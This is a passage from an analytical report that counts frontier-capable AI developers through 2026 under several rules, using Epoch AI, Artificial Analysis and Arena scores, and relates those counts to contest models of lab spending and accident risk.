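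Mistral is still releasing models but has fallen far behind. Its Medium 3.5 scored 142.5 in April 2026, just below what OpenAI's o1 had scored 16 months earlier. When Mistral dropped out, the number of states with a frontier-capable developer fell from three to two. Meta also dropped out but came back. Its Llama 4 Maverick scored 133 in April 2025, when the leader had 145, and a year later its Muse Spark scored 152.6. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reports that between the two releases Meta overhauled its AI effort and invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, whose chief executive came to lead the work.

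### Did xAI leave the frontier in the spring of 2026?

In February 2026, Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) listed xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic as frontier companies. By April, a widely shared view held that xAI had lost that status. Smith's *US Closed-Source AI Models Maintain Frontier Lead, Meta Re-Enters Race* reported an analysis in which xAI had "fallen from frontier status for now", along with Mistral. The article does not say whose analysis it was, and it appeared on gentic.news, which publishes AI-generated summaries of other people's posts.

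The earliest version of the claim on the same site is in Smith (2026), *The AI Frontier Narrows*, dated 13 March, which attributes it to Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School. In a post on X about the results of xAI's Grok 4.2, Mollick wrote that frontier models were "really a three way race at this point". He did not name the three, and Smith filled in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Another summary, gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick*, says Mollick's view was that Meta and xAI had both failed to keep up with those labs.

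The scores from that month do not clearly support a count of three. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses ratings from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In March 2026, xAI ranked second with 1,495 points, behind Anthropic (1,503) and ahead of Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481). Epoch AI's index ranked xAI fourth, but its score of 152.1 was still higher than that of any model that existed before mid-November 2025. By the six-month rule, there were four frontier-capable developers on 13 March: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

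Mollick's count follows from a stricter rule. OpenAI led the index with 158.6, Anthropic and Google were both within four points, and xAI was 6.5 points behind. The choice between the two counts matters a great deal in Gan's scenario, where labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research if there are three of them and 95% if there are four.

Events over the next two months seemed to support Mollick's view. xAI's next model, Grok 4.3 Beta, scored three points lower than Grok 4.20. In May, *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) suggested that SpaceX "may be waving the white flag" on xAI's behalf by leasing computing power to Anthropic.

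Under the six-month rule, the number of qualifying developers fell from seven to three on 18 May. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro exactly six months earlier, so the score a developer needed rose that day from 150.3 to 153.1. xAI, Meta, Moonshot and Zhipu dropped out, although their models had not changed.

xAI was back within three months. Grok 4.6 scored 61 in August on the separate index that Artificial Analysis runs, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) notes that this was 23 points more than Grok 4.3. Investors were less sure. John Belton, a portfolio manager, told Axios, "I wouldn't say they've caught up to OpenAI or Anthropic", and the same article points out that both leaders had stronger models they had not released.

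Anyone who removed xAI from the count in March would have had to put it back in August. For a model of spending, it is better to count a developer as long as it has the computing power to return to the frontier, as xAI did throughout with its two Colossus data centres.

### Scores at the end of 2026

Google fell behind while xAI was returning. Its best model on Epoch AI's index in early August was still Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, which missed the six-month line by half a point. Axios reported an exodus of senior researchers from Google, including its chief scientist. The four developers that passed on 2 August were OpenAI and Anthropic from the US and Moonshot and Alibaba from China. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 also finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's text ranking.

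Google recovered in the autumn. Mantell and Stewart report in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's index that month, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which tied for first. These scores change as new test results arrive. Lee's earlier *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Fable 5.1 at 164 and Astra at 166.

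The next table shows the August scores on Epoch AI's index alongside the most recent scores from Artificial Analysis, which introduced version 5 of its index in October.

| Developer | Epoch AI, best model by 2 August 2026 | Artificial Analysis, October or November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Claude Fable 5.2, first place |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 62 |
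| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 154.6 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 60 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, 157.3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max, 156.4 | 50 or less |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash, 154.4 | V4.1 Flash, 32 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1, 154.3 | 50 or less |
| xAI | Grok 4.5, 153.9 | 50 or less |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.2, 152.0 | GLM-5.3, 32 |

The entries of "50 or less" follow from the October ranking, in which Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. The November scores come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). That month, three companies had models at about 60 or above, and every other developer's latest known score was at least ten points lower.

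Part of that gap comes from a change of tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leader on the old version of the index and 12 points behind on the new one, 60% of which uses private questions or answers. A rule that admitted developers within seven points of the leader would have counted Moonshot under the old version but not the new one. The overall score on the new index also doesn't show some developers' strengths. Five developers lead at least one of its nine tests, including Moonshot on a test of computer terminal work and Meta on one that uses PDF documents.

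On 5 December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google met the six-month rule on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot met it on the index that Raschka used, where it was 93 days behind on 3 December. xAI probably met it too, since Grok 4.6 had matched a model less than five months old. Amazon's Ergo was within days of the limit. That makes at most six developers. The three certain ones are those Mollick's readers had in mind in March.

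On that date, the one-year rule required matching Gemini 3 Pro's score of 153.1. Eight developers had already done so by August: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI.

### Which trends depend on the rule

The number of frontier-capable developers jumped between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024 under every rule that can be applied to both dates. The number of states with such a developer has since fallen. After Mistral dropped out in 2025, only the United States and China had a developer within a year of the leader.

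The change in the number of frontier-capable developers between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 depends on the counting rule. The table adds two variants. The first allows a margin of 1.5 points on the six-month rule, roughly the uncertainty in a recent score. The second counts developers within seven points of the leader, the frontier's average six-month gain since September 2024.

| Rule | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | August 2026 |
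|---|---|---|---|
| Within a year | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| Within six months | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Within six months, with a margin of 1.5 points | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Within seven points | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The six-month count halved during 2025, while the seven-point count tripled. The two counts began the year far apart because OpenAI's reasoning models had raised the best score by almost 13 points in the second half of 2024. A developer could match the best model of June 2024 and still be far behind o1 in December, so six developers qualified under the six-month rule but only OpenAI qualified under the seven-point rule.

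The six-month count is also unstable without a margin. On 1 November 2025, only OpenAI passed, because Anthropic and xAI were each less than 0.2 points short. Alibaba has entered and left six times since September 2024 if short gaps count. A contest model needs a stable number, so the count with a margin, or an average over several months, is a better input.

Arena ratings suggest that the leaders moved closer together in 2025. Stanford HAI reports that the gap between the first and fourth companies was about 97 points in the previous year's edition and fewer than 25 in March 2026. In early 2023, the gap between OpenAI and Google was 205 points. On Arena's scale, which resembles the one used in chess, a model that leads by d points is expected to win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of comparisons. The leader would win about 76% of votes with a lead of 205 points, 64% with 97 and 53% with 22,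 the gap between first and fourth in March 2026.

Stanford HAI lists six companies in the top tier, the other two being Alibaba (1,449 points) and DeepSeek (1,424). Its report also scores two more Chinese models above Alibaba's, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview (1,464) and Zhipu's GLM-5 (1,454), so at least eight developers score as high as DeepSeek or higher. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that a high Arena ranking partly reflects adaptation to the site, so the gaps among the top four may be a little larger than they appear.

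Which column to use depends on the model. In a lottery contest, the relevant developers are those that could still win. The six-month count of four in August 2026 gives an outlay share of 75%, or 88% with the margin. In an all-pay auction only the top two matter, and since 2023 these have nearly always come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The one-year count better suits a model in which each developer adds its own hazard, because a lab a year behind can still cause an accident. If every developer carried an independent 10% risk, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 34% with four developers and 69% with 11.

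### The forecast from 2018

In 2018, Naudé and Dimitri expected "half a dozen or so" serious contenders. By the six-month rule, no year ended with more than two until 2024, which ended with six.

Naudé and Dimitri based their guess on five companies. Google and Alibaba have both been within six months of the leader, Amazon came close to that limit in December 2026, and IBM and Tencent have had no scored model near the front. Three of the six frontier-capable developers at the end of 2024, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, did not exist in 2018.
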